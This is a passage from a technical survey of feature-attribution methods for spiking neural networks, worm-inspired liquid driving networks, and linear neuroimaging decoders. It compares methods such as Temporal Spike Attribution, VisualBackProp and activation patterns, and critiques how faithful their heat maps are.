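Kim and Panda's own method, the Spike Activation Map, does not use gradients. It is based on the biological observation that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. A neuron's score at time t is the sum of contributions from its earlier spikes. A spike at time t′ contributes exp(−γ|t − t′|), where γ sets how quickly a spike's contribution decays. With γ = 0.5, a neuron that spiked one and two steps ago scores 0.97, while one that spiked five and ten steps ago scores 0.09. Adding the scores of all the channels at each position gives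 a heat map for every time step.

The calculation does not use a neuron's outgoing weights or the class the network chose. A neuron that strongly opposes the chosen class therefore scores as highly as one that supports it if both fire at the same rate. The map shows where the network is active, which may or may not affect the output.

Bitar and colleagues' tests support this. On photographs, deleting spikes in the order given by the Spike Activation Map did less damage than deleting them at random, while deleting them in the reverse order did more. On the gesture recordings, the original order did more damage than the reverse. Bitar and colleagues suggest that activity in the photograph network may largely reflect suppression, but they have no firm explanation. Someone with a new network would not know in advance which way to read the map.

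*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) describes Temporal Spike Attribution. This method starts with the same fading score for each neuron's spikes, but multiplies it by the neuron's outgoing weights. It repeats this layer by layer, adding up all the paths from an input to an output, and then multiplies the result by the probability of the class. Because inhibitory connections have negative weights, the final score can show whether an input supports or opposes the class.

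*SVEBI* (De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to produce a map for a particular class. It also avoids surrogate gradients, because these "are not the actual gradients of the model". The method runs the training images through the network and records each filter's activity, averaged over time. It then fits a weighted sum of these activities to predict the network's chosen class, limiting the total size of the weights so that only a few filters have nonzero weights. To explain a new image, it combines the activity maps of the filters selected for the predicted class. De Laet and colleagues report that the resulting heat maps are comparable to or better than those of existing methods.

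SVEBI selects filters by correlation, so it can pick a filter that is active whenever the network outputs "dog" but doesn't influence that output. If two filters carry the same information, the limit on the weights may keep only one of them. The averaging also discards timing. A filter that fires in the first two of eight steps gets the same average as one that fires in the last two, although the leak may make the later spikes far more effective. Switching off the selected filters would show whether the network's output depends on them.

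### Silence as a cause

A neuron can also fire because an input did not spike. For example, the neuron that receives two spikes could also have an inhibitory input with a weight of −0.6. The potential is 1.2 and the neuron fires if this input stays silent, but a spike from it would reduce the potential to 0.6 and prevent firing. The neuron therefore needs the inhibitory input to stay silent, just as it needs each of the two spikes.

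Several methods cannot capture the influence of a silent input. The Spike Activation Map scores only spikes, so it has nothing to score there. Integrated gradients with a no-spike baseline always give a silent input a score of zero. A surrogate saliency map does better. It gives the silent input −0.144, correctly indicating that a spike there would work against firing.

Nguyen and colleagues built a version of Temporal Spike Attribution that scores absent spikes. Each step without a spike counts as −1/B times the fading value a spike would have, where B is the number of neurons in the layer. For the three inputs in the example, each spike at the current step contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the silent inhibitory input contributes −1/3 × −0.6 = 0.2. A silent excitatory input would get −0.2. The factor 1/B only roughly accounts for how the effect of one silence depends on all the other inputs,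 so the 0.2 is not a measured effect.

To compare the versions, the team trained networks to recognise activities such as sleeping or having breakfast, using data from motion and contact sensors recorded in two homes over 35 days. They then flipped stretches of the input in order of their scores, turning spikes into silence and silence into spikes. The table gives the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where lower is better.

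| Network | Spike Activation Map | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes only | Temporal Spike Attribution, with absent spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Two layers | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Three layers | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Counting absent spikes helped at every depth. It also helped on artificial data from two sensors, where silence from both sensors was one of the four classes. In the home data, the absence of bathroom activity helped the network recognise breakfast. Adding the weights alone made a clear difference only in the one-layer network.

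In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled all the stretches with a score of zero and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same. With absent spikes included, it did at least 96% of the time. This result deserves less trust because this version gives almost every moment a nonzero score, which leaves very little to shuffle.

The method also works less well in deeper networks. It multiplies weights smaller than 1 across layers, so the scores shrink towards zero, and they tend to flip between positive and negative from one moment to the next. Nguyen and colleagues call it a starting point and say it isn't mature enough for use.

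Neurons in ordinary networks can also encode absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activity. A negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, plus some other source of positive input, is enough to build such a neuron. The paper's biological example is a motion detector in the fruit fly, which responds to rightward motion as long as there is no leftward motion. This lets the fly distinguish something moving past from a looming predator, which produces motion in several directions.

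Under this definition, something missing from a photograph is a cause only if adding it would change the neuron's activity. Without this restriction, all of the countless things missing from the photograph would count as causes.

An attribution computed on a picture of an Irish setter cannot highlight a spaniel's snout, because the snout is not in the picture. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other things and look for features with negative scores. In a toy example, one output detects images without a green pixel. On such images, integrated gradients highlight the red and blue pixels, which only provide the positive input. On images with a green pixel, the method gives that pixel a negative score, which shows that the output depends on its absence.

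To see whether trained image classifiers do this too, the team took the 100 images that most excited each unit in a late layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In the VGG19 network, average activity was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch as a control, and 0.94 with a patch chosen from those that excited the unit least. Two other networks showed a similar pattern, though the drop was much smaller in one of them, a vision transformer.

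Ignoring the effect of a feature's absence can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. Penalising attributions to the patch for the "benign" output stopped the network from using the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it still used the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer. When the team also penalised the patch's negative attributions for the "malignant" output, accuracy on images without patches rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

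Hesse and colleagues conclude that they have removed the bias, but another of their results suggests that some of it remained. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one, up from 17% after the first correction.

### Minimal sufficient sets of pixels

The on-off behaviour of spikes interferes with gradients but suits logic, since a spike can be treated as true or false. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, use this to produce explanations that come with a proof. Their networks recognise handwritten digits and have a single hidden layer. The weights are restricted to 0 and 1, or to −1, 0 and 1, and the neurons don't leak.

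They introduce one true-or-false variable for each neuron at each time step, which is true if the neuron fires. A logical formula then states exactly when that happens. Take a neuron with three inputs, a, b and c, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2 that it fires on reaching. If it starts with a potential of zero, the formula is

fires ↔ (a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)

If the neuron carries over some potential from the previous step, it needs fewer inputs to fire, so its formula changes. Together, the formulas make up a Boolean causal model. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier prove that this model allows exactly the same patterns of firing as the network, without a smooth substitute or any other approximation.

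They compute abductive explanations from this model. An abductive explanation is a set of actual input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Dropping any value from the set removes that guarantee. In the earlier puzzle, where a, b and c all spike, the pair a and b is one such explanation. Adding c would be redundant, and a alone would not be enough. A surrogate gradient instead assigns credit to all three spikes.

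But a and c would also guarantee the output, and so would b and c. The algorithm starts with every input value and tries to drop them one at a time, and the order determines which pair it returns. At each step, a program called a solver checks whether the remaining values still guarantee the output. If they don't, the dropped value goes back in. Trying to drop a first leaves b and c, while trying c first leaves a and b. A pixel's absence from the explanation therefore doesn't mean that the network ignored it.

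For the digits, the explanation relates the output at one chosen time step to the pixels at that step. It can include pixels that are off as well as on, so the absence of spikes needs no special treatment. It leaves out earlier spikes, although they may have charged the neurons.

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier tried two kinds of solver. A SAT solver works with purely logical formulas, which have to list every combination of inputs that makes a neuron fire. A neuron with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10 has 184,756 minimal combinations. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic, so the formula can simply state that the inputs add up to at least 10.

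| Task and weights | Hidden neurons | Mean time, SAT | Mean time, SMT | Pixels in explanation, out of 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits, 0 or 1 | 8 | 11.1 hours | 3 minutes | 98 |
| Three digits, 0 or 1 | 16 | 5.8 hours | 8 minutes | 214 |
| Three digits, 0 or 1 | 32 | 10.7 hours | 8 minutes | 164 |
| Ten digits, −1, 0 or 1 | 32 | not reported | 60 minutes | 280 |
| Ten digits, −1, 0 or 1 | 64 | not reported | 47 minutes | 432 |
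| Ten digits, −1, 0 or 1 | 128 | not reported | 16 minutes | 437 |

The times don't rise steadily with the number of hidden neurons, and the largest network was the quickest of those that recognised all ten digits. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier argue that the method scales well with image size because the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. However, each check is a hard problem whose worst-case time can grow exponentially. A network with 128 hidden neurons is also tiny, and restricting the weights reduces accuracy. The ten-digit networks got between 85% and 92% of the test images right.

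Explanations can also be too long to be useful. Few people would learn much from one that includes 437 of an image's 784 pixels. Explanations get this long partly because the guarantee has to hold for every possible setting of the other pixels, including random speckle that nobody would mistake for a digit. If the guarantee only had to hold for realistic images, explanations could be much shorter, but someone would first have to define "realistic" in terms that a solver can use.

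Kar, Lorini and Masquelier also compared their explanations with SHAP. Some pixels in their networks have no connection to the hidden layer, so they cannot affect the output. They proved that no such pixel can appear in an abductive explanation as a spiking input, but SHAP often marked these pixels as relevant. Unconnected pixels made up 57% of the pixels whose SHAP scores passed a chosen cut-off with 10,000 samples, and 37% with a million samples.

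They attribute this to SHAP treating the network as a black box. Sampling error seems to cause much of it, since the share fell as the number of samples rose. An exact Shapley value computed by switching pixels independently would be zero for a pixel that never changes the output. Assigning zero to unconnected pixels is also an easy test to pass, since a surrogate gradient does so and takes a fraction of a second to compute. Unlike SHAP or a gradient, the logical method guarantees that the chosen pixels are sufficient.

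### Spiking transformers

Newer spiking networks are often transformers, and some of these add a second kind of on-off unit. In an image transformer, attention sets how much each patch draws on every other. Some spiking versions apply a threshold to attention, so that one patch either draws on another or doesn't. In *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (October 2026), Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot measured how this threshold affects integrated gradients. They trained small transformers on photographs in ten classes, reaching 64% accuracy, and explained 300 images for each of three training runs.

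With surrogate gradients, the pixel attributions added up to a total that missed the change in output by a median of 24%. The team also attributed the output to the attention links. These attributions added up almost perfectly in a version of the network with ordinary units, but missed by 6.5% with spiking neurons. This is good evidence that the surrogates cause the error, and it means the scores from Bitar's version of integrated gradients are not exact shares of an output.

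Attributions can still be useful as a ranking. When Sotero and colleagues blacked out patches in the order given by integrated gradients, the predicted class's probability averaged 0.20 over the whole deletion, compared with 0.40 for a random order.

Sotero and colleagues describe the gap between network and surrogate in terms of temperature, which in physics measures random motion. At temperature zero, a unit follows its threshold exactly. As the temperature rises, it fires more randomly. The surrogate is the slope of the firing probability at some temperature above zero, which agrees with Gygax and Zenke's result. A spiking transformer therefore runs at temperature zero but trains with the gradients of a network at a higher temperature.

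Their own method, thermal integration, uses real changes in temperature and no gradients. It first heats all the units so that they fire at random, at the same average rate as in normal operation. It then cools the units in one patch at a time, in several stages and in random order, and credits each change in the output to the patch just cooled. The credits are successive steps from the heated network's output to the normal one, so they add up exactly to the difference between the two.

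The comparison with other methods revealed a bias in the tests. The team ran deletion and insertion tests in which removed patches turned black, blurred or grey. Shapley sampling, which also removes patches, won every test that used the same kind of removal as it did, but could drop to sixth or seventh place out of ten on the others. Its maps with black and with blurred patches had a correlation of only 0.31. Thermal integration always came second or fourth, which makes it the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of removal is appropriate.

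The method still uses a baseline, but moves it inside the network, where it is the state of random firing. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In a variant that heated only the attention links and turned on half of them instead of the usual share, the ranking was no better than random.

Thermal integration also needs many runs of the network, 13,328 per image compared with 1,040 for Shapley sampling. Its maps are noisy, with an average correlation of 0.63 between maps from two halves of the same samples. The method works best when most of the information passes through on-off units. In the version with ordinary units in place of spiking neurons, information could reach the output without passing through anything the method heats, and thermal integration ranked eighth out of ten.

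## Attention maps of worm-inspired driving networks

Liquid networks, like spiking networks, are built from neuron-like parts, and their neurons respond faster or slower depending on the input. Their designers argue that they are also small enough for people to understand. The best-known example is the worm-inspired network that steers a car. Part of the evidence that it is interpretable comes from heat maps laid over the camera's view of the road.

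### Nineteen neurons behind a camera

The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues changed the parameters of a model of a worm circuit and used it to control robots, including a rover that parked itself. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues designed a network for driving. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, here camera images into steering commands.

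A convolutional front end condenses each image into 32 numbers, which feed a sparse network of 19 control neurons and 253 synapses. Twelve interneurons receive the numbers and pass signals to six command neurons, which connect to one another and so retain information from earlier images. One motor neuron produces the output.

Each control neuron has a potential x that changes according to

dx/dt = g × (e − x) + Σⱼ gⱼ × pⱼ × (eⱼ − x)

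The first term is a leak of strength g, which pulls the potential towards a resting level e. Each synapse j pulls it towards another level, eⱼ. The strength of that pull is the synapse's full strength, gⱼ, times the share of its channels that are open, pⱼ, and this share depends on the sending neuron's activity. The neuron's time constant, which measures how slowly it settles, is 1 divided by the total strength of these pulls, g + Σⱼ gⱼpⱼ. If the leak has a strength of 1 and the only synapse has a strength of 3, the time constant is 1 when the channels are closed and 1/4 when they are all open, so opening them makes the neuron settle four times as fast.

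This equation describes chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that opens channels in the next. Electrical synapses pass current directly and have a fixed strength, so the time constant is fixed too. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) shows that an older design, the continuous-time recurrent network, amounts to a network of electrical synapses.

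The control network is a small part of the whole system. In *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, the doctoral thesis behind the driving work, Hasani (2020) counts 1,065 trainable parameters in the control network and 79,420 in the front end, which is an ordinary convolutional network. The front end therefore contains almost 99% of the system's trainable parameters.

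### The case for interpretability

Lechner's team claims that its network is easier to interpret than networks that are orders of magnitude larger. In *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani told AIhub that people can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that the network focuses on the curbside and the horizon.

Some of the evidence comes from tests in a real car on a private track, which compared the worm-inspired network with a purely convolutional network, a continuous-time network and an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with gates that control its memory. When the researchers added random noise to the camera images, the worm-inspired network left the road much less often than the others. Its heat maps were brightest at the road's horizon, while those of the LSTM and the convolutional network mostly highlighted the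 roadsides. Hasani describes the horizon pattern as the desirable causal structure for keeping in lane.

The thesis also reports that a single principal component, meaning one shared pattern of rising and falling, accounted for 92% of the variation in the control neurons' activity. This makes the activity easy to summarise, but it fits poorly with the claim about individual cells, because each neuron's role is hard to infer from its activity if the activity of most neurons rises and falls together.

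Hasani's definition of interpretability includes robustness, along with causality, fairness and trust. By that definition, the crash results count as direct evidence that the network is interpretable. They don't show that anyone understands how it steers, and the case for that depends more on the activity plots and heat maps.

### How VisualBackProp makes a map

The heat maps come from VisualBackProp, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) introduced in *VisualBackProp* as a debugging tool for self-driving cars. Papers on liquid networks call its output a saliency map or an attention map, although the method computes no gradient and has nothing to do with the attention weights of a transformer. Grad-CAM uses the grids of activity, or feature maps, from one convolutional layer. VisualBackProp combines those from all the layers:

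1. Average the feature maps of each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Take the grid of the deepest layer and enlarge it to the size of the one before. Each value spreads over all the positions that its filter covered, with every weight set to 1, and overlapping values add up.
3. Multiply the enlarged grid, position by position, by the averaged grid of that earlier layer.
4. Repeat the last two steps down to the image, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

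The deep layers are supposed to contain mostly relevant information, and the shallow ones supply the detail. In a small example, the image has four pixels and the front end has two layers. The first layer has one position per pixel, with averages of 0, 3, 1 and 1. The second has two positions, each covering two pixels, with averages of 2 and 1.

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
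| First layer, averaged | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second layer, averaged and enlarged | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Finished map | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If the control neurons ignore the second layer's left position and steer only by its right one, pixel 2 has no effect on the steering but is still the brightest pixel on the map.

Bojarski and colleagues do offer a theoretical justification. They trace every path from a pixel X to the last convolutional layer and define the pixel's contribution to that layer as

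X × Σ over paths of Π [a/(a + b)] × w

where a, b and w are the activation, bias and weight at each step of a path. They prove that VisualBackProp instead computes, up to a constant factor,

X × Σ over paths of Π a

They argue that the two formulas are close when filters are small, because small filters create few paths. This isn't fully convincing, because a connection with a weight of zero transmits nothing, yet a path through it counts in full as long as the units along it are active. Both formulas also stop at the last convolutional layer, before the steering command.

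The practical evidence is somewhat better. VisualBackProp took 2 milliseconds per image and LRP took 24.6, and their maps of road scenes looked very similar. LRP starts from the output, so the resemblance gives VisualBackProp some indirect support. But Bojarski's team compared the maps only by eye, and their steering networks had no recurrent neurons. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls VisualBackProp a "computationally efficient heuristic" and found no notable use of gradient-based maps in this kind of driving research at the time.

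### What the front end can reveal

A VisualBackProp map of a neural circuit policy does not depend on the activity of the 19 control neurons or the steering command. Replacing all 1,065 control parameters with random numbers would not change the map for any image, though the car would probably leave the road. The method therefore necessarily fails a randomization test of the control network. The map also does not reflect the network's memory, so an image has the same map after a left bend as after a right one, even though the steering may differ.

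Hasani explains that the analysis covers only the convolutional layers because all the networks had them, and the aim was to compare how they developed during training. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, explain why differences are to be expected. During training, the steering error passes back through the recurrent neurons to the convolutional front end, so the type of recurrent network influences which features the front end learns.

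Comparing maps between models is useful because, if two systems have the same front-end design and training but different control networks, a consistent difference between their maps probably reflects the control networks. The maps also give some information about which signals are available for steering, since a region that activates no unit in the last convolutional layer sends no positive signal onwards. But they can't show which of these signals the control neurons use, or whether a bright region pushes the steering left or right.

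Comparing the models fairly requires the same training settings, which the 2020 experiments did not use. The worm-inspired network's front end had a learning rate of 0.000025, one twentieth of the rate used for the other networks. The training settings may partly explain why attention fell on the horizon in some networks and on the roadside in others. The two later studies each report a single learning rate for all their models.

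Researchers can also train a network to produce a particular map. In *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs*, Bisla and Choromanska (2018) penalised image classifiers when their VisualBackProp maps differed from an outline of the object. On one benchmark, penalising only the brightness outside the outline raised average precision from 0.858 to 0.882, so training the map can improve the classifier. On another, where the outlines were crude boxes, requiring the map to fill the box lowered precision from 0.260 to 0.248, so a map that covers the right object does not guarantee a better classifier.

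### Similar maps under noise

Farsang's 2024 study separated the effects of synapse type and wiring. The team trained five networks to imitate human drivers on summer and winter roads, then tested them in a simulator where each steering decision changes the next image. The worm-inspired networks' attention maps highlighted only the road and its edges, while those of the fully connected networks also highlighted areas beside the road.

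To measure how stable the maps were, the team compared each map with one for the same image plus noise, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). In the version that Hasani used, it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C)(2σ₁₂ + D) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C)(σ₁² + σ₂² + D)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two maps' average brightnesses, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance. C and D are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. The liquid network with worm-inspired wiring had the most stable maps. Farsang and Grosu later compared nine kinds of recurrent network, each with 19 fully connected neurons, on 1,600 pairs of maps per season. Maps were most stable in networks where the input changes both synapse strength and the neuron's capacitance, which also affects the neuron's speed.

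Stability is useful in a controller, but it doesn't show that a map is faithful. A method that drew the same picture for every image would get a perfect SSIM of 1. A faithful map should change whenever noise changes what the network relies on. Bojarski's team shows an example in which the left lane marking disappears between two frames and the bright area moves to the right marking, so a high SSIM between those two maps would be a fault.

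Map stability doesn't reliably predict safe driving. With strong noise in summer, the network with the most stable maps crashed in 11% of runs, compared with 5% for a larger network with fixed time constants.

### Neurons that follow the road

The same two studies measured how closely each neuron's activity follows the road. They calculated the correlation over time for each neuron, then averaged the absolute values across all neurons. The table shows Farsang's 2024 results, with the crash rates under strong noise.

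| Time constants | Wiring | Neurons | Correlation, summer / winter | Crashes, summer / winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Worm-inspired | 19 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 11% / 1% |
| Liquid | Fully connected | 19 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 18% / 2% |
| Fixed | Worm-inspired | 19 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 20% / 8% |
| Fixed | Worm-inspired | 64 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 5% / 3% |
| Fixed | Fully connected | 64 | 0.40 / 0.32 | 68% / 25% |

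Worm-inspired wiring clearly raises the correlation in networks with fixed time constants. Size doesn't explain this, because Farsang and Grosu got almost the same low values, 0.39 and 0.32, with 19 fully connected neurons. Networks of liquid neurons score well with either wiring. In the 2026 study, the network the researchers consider most interpretable scored 0.77 in winter, but its summer score of 0.65 was no better than an ordinary liquid network's 0.67.

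These numbers show that many of the neurons carry a signal related to the road, which makes their activity easier to interpret, but they don't show what the neurons do. If one neuron sets the steering and another copies its activity but has no outgoing connections, both correlate equally well with the road, yet removing the copy changes nothing. A neuron that becomes active only when the car is about to leave the road might prevent a crash, but it would have a low correlation over a normal drive. The 2026 study also uses the network's own sequence of steering predictions as the "road", so some correlation is expected from neurons that help produce those predictions.

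*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) takes a different approach to compact networks, starting from the hypothesis that a network is easier to interpret if each neuron represents one type of learned strategy. This standard is more demanding than following the road, but a neuron could meet it and still have little influence on the steering.

### Silencing neurons and covering the road edge

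Neither of Farsang's studies silences neurons or covers parts of the image, though both tests would be easy to run. To silence a neuron, a researcher could replay a recorded drive, hold that neuron at its average activity and measure how much the steering command changes. Hasani's thesis already relates the behaviour of LSTM cells to the loss of accuracy when they are removed. If the steering changed most when the researcher silenced the neurons whose activity follows the road most closely, the correlations would be a reasonable guide to the neurons' roles.

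Because the control network has only 19 neurons, a computer could try all 524,288 possible combinations of them on a short recording and calculate exact Shapley values. This would be impractical with 64 neurons, which have about 18 billion billion combinations.

Testing the heat maps requires changing the image. A researcher could cover the highlighted road edge with texture from the surrounding ground, then do the same to an equally large area that is dark on the map. If the map is faithful, covering the edge should change the steering much more than covering the dark area. Each cover should stay in place for several frames, because the command neurons retain information from earlier ones. The researcher could also cover the left and right edges separately and then together, since a network that can steer by either edge may hardly react until both are covered.

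## Important to the model, or informative about the brain

A model can depend heavily on an input that contains none of the signal it decodes. Suppose two sensors record from a person's head. Sensor 1 picks up a brain signal s plus noise d, such as the heartbeat, and sensor 2 picks up only the noise. If s and d are each 1 or −1, independently of each other, there are four equally likely cases:

| Signal s | Noise d | Sensor 1 (s + d) | Sensor 2 (d) | Sensor 1 − sensor 2 |
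|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Sensor 1 reads 0 in half of the cases, and that reading doesn't determine the signal. Sensor 2 is useless alone because it reads 1 equally often for either signal. Subtracting sensor 2 from sensor 1 always gives the right answer, so the best decoder has weights 1 and −1. A map of the sizes of these weights would show two equally important sensors. Sensor 2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

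The example is adapted from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which warns neuroscientists against reading decoder weights as maps of brain function. In another of the paper's examples, the sensor with no signal gets twice the weight of the sensor with the signal. The suppressor can also be a period of time. A decoder that detects the response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus, and so give that activity a large weight even though it contains no response to the stimulus.

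### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose mapping how each sensor varies with the decoder's output, which they call the activation pattern. For a decoder with one output, it is proportional to the covariance of each sensor with that output. All the averages in the example are zero, so the covariance is just the average product:

Sensor 1: (2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−2) × (−1))/4 = 1

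Sensor 2: (1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1))/4 = 0

The suppressor now scores 0. In general, the pattern is a = Σw/σ², where w is the weight vector, Σ is the sensor covariance matrix, and σ² is the variance of the output. Weights and patterns can differ greatly when sensors are correlated, as they nearly always are in brain recordings.

The weights convert recordings into signal, while the pattern describes how the signal appears in the recordings. An encoding model already goes from stimulus to recordings, so a map of which voxels it predicts well doesn't have this problem. A map of which parts of the stimulus matter to the model still can, because the model may use one image feature to cancel an irrelevant part of another.

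The pattern's accuracy depends on the decoder's. Decoders of brain recordings often include a penalty on large weights, and one such penalty changes the weights in the example to 0.4 and −0.2. Some noise then leaks into the output, and the covariances become 0.6 and 0.2, which gives the suppressor a nonzero score again. Using the true signal instead of the decoder's output returns that score to 0, but the resulting map doesn't depend on the decoder. With ordinary least squares and no penalty, the two maps are identical. An activation pattern can therefore be a good map of the data while revealing very little about the particular model.

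Many neuroscientists have adopted the method. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a guide for researchers, advises against interpreting decoder weights as physiology and recommends transforming them first. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this transformation in its analysis of magnetic recordings of brain activity, then drops the signs of the resulting patterns because they can depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled.

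### From linear decoders to deep networks

A linear decoder is the simplest neural network, and an attribution method that marks suppressors in it is not guaranteed to avoid them in a deep network. For a linear model, saliency maps, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all reduce to the weights, which are 1 and −1 here.

Multiplying the weights by the inputs doesn't help. In the second row of the table, sensor 1 reads 0 and sensor 2 reads −1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation both assign 0 to sensor 1 and the whole output of 1 to sensor 2. The version of SHAP that keeps the correlations between features, which Chen and colleagues consider true to the data, assigns 1/2 to each sensor. Sensor 2 gets half because its reading determines the output once sensor 1's reading is known.

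Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested how much this matters with 64 pixels instead of two sensors. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images each, using the formula

image = λ₁ × a × y + λ₂ × d × ρ + λ₃ × η

Here y is the class, 1 or −1, and a is a fixed signal pattern with one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength ρ varies at random. The last term, η, is noise correlated between pixels. The λs set the strength of each part. Only the pixels in the signal pattern have a statistical relation to the class, so a method that highlights the upper right corner has marked a suppressor.

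The team trained linear classifiers and scored each method by how well it ranked signal pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, the classifiers were almost always right. Activation patterns and three closely related methods scored close to 1. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, while LIME and permutation importance scored around 0.6. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled. Some methods rated the upper right corner, which has no signal, above the lower left, which has only signal and background noise.

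Activation patterns had an advantage because the pixels counted as "correct" were those that vary with the class, which is what the method estimates. How often the other methods marked suppressors is more informative. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which apply the idea to each unit of a network, were among the winning methods, but their maps for single images looked like the average map and hardly like the image. They are therefore poor at explaining why a decoder made a particular decision.

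In a companion paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) used algebra instead of simulation. They analyzed one informative feature and one suppressor whose noise has correlation c with the noise in the informative feature. The best classifier's weight on the suppressor is −c × s₁/s₂ times its weight on the informative feature, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. A suppressor with little noise can therefore get a weight larger in magnitude than that of the feature whose noise it helps to cancel.

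| Suppressor gets a nonzero score | Suppressor gets zero |
|---|---|
| Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation | Activation patterns |
| Integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME | PatternNet, PatternAttribution |
| Counterfactual explanations | Feature importance ranking measure |
| Permutation importance, deletion | Average output at each value of the feature |

All the methods on the right use the correlations in the training data, but that alone does not prevent a method from marking the suppressor. The version of SHAP that uses these correlations still marks it.

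### Are these explanations incorrect?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn these results into a general argument:

1. People use explanations to check models, to discover new relationships and to decide what to change in the world. These uses assume that a highlighted feature is related to the target.
2. A method fit for these uses should therefore give a nonzero score only to features with a statistical association with the target.
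3. Popular methods also give nonzero scores to suppressors, which have no such association.
4. These methods are therefore not reliable for those uses, and what they produce is not a correct explanation in that sense.

Popular methods provably mark suppressors, at least for linear models. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that an explanation should be about the target. The decoder uses sensor 2, so a faithful account of the decoder has to include it. If that sensor comes loose and reads 0, the output becomes s + d, and the decoder loses the signal in half of the cases. An engineer whose map gave sensor 2 a score of 0 might leave it off the headset.

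Deletion tests support the engineer's view, since removing a suppressor makes predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests because methods that mark suppressors as important can then pass as faithful. But the tests are still appropriate for finding out which inputs the model uses.

Their best reply is that "using a feature" is less clear than it sounds. If the heartbeat gets stronger, both sensors change and the decoder's output stays the same. The decoder reads sensor 2 precisely so that its output won't depend on the noise. The disagreement comes from mixing up different changes:

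| What changes | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain signal rises by 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The noise rises by 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| A fault makes sensor 2 read 1 too high | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The activation pattern, (1, 0), describes how the sensors respond when the brain signal changes. The weight of −1 describes how a faulty sensor affects the output. Both descriptions are correct, so sensor 2 should score 0 if the map is meant to explain the brain and −1 if it is meant to explain the decoder.

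Haufe and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that most existing methods look for the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features those are. They also want separate definitions of correctness for different purposes. Their argument against reading a decoder's heat map as a map of the brain is convincing, but it doesn't show that the heat map misrepresents the decoder.

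It also identifies a gap in explanations of models. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another feature. A faithful attribution shows that the model uses the applicant's sex but not why, and finding out requires knowledge of the data.

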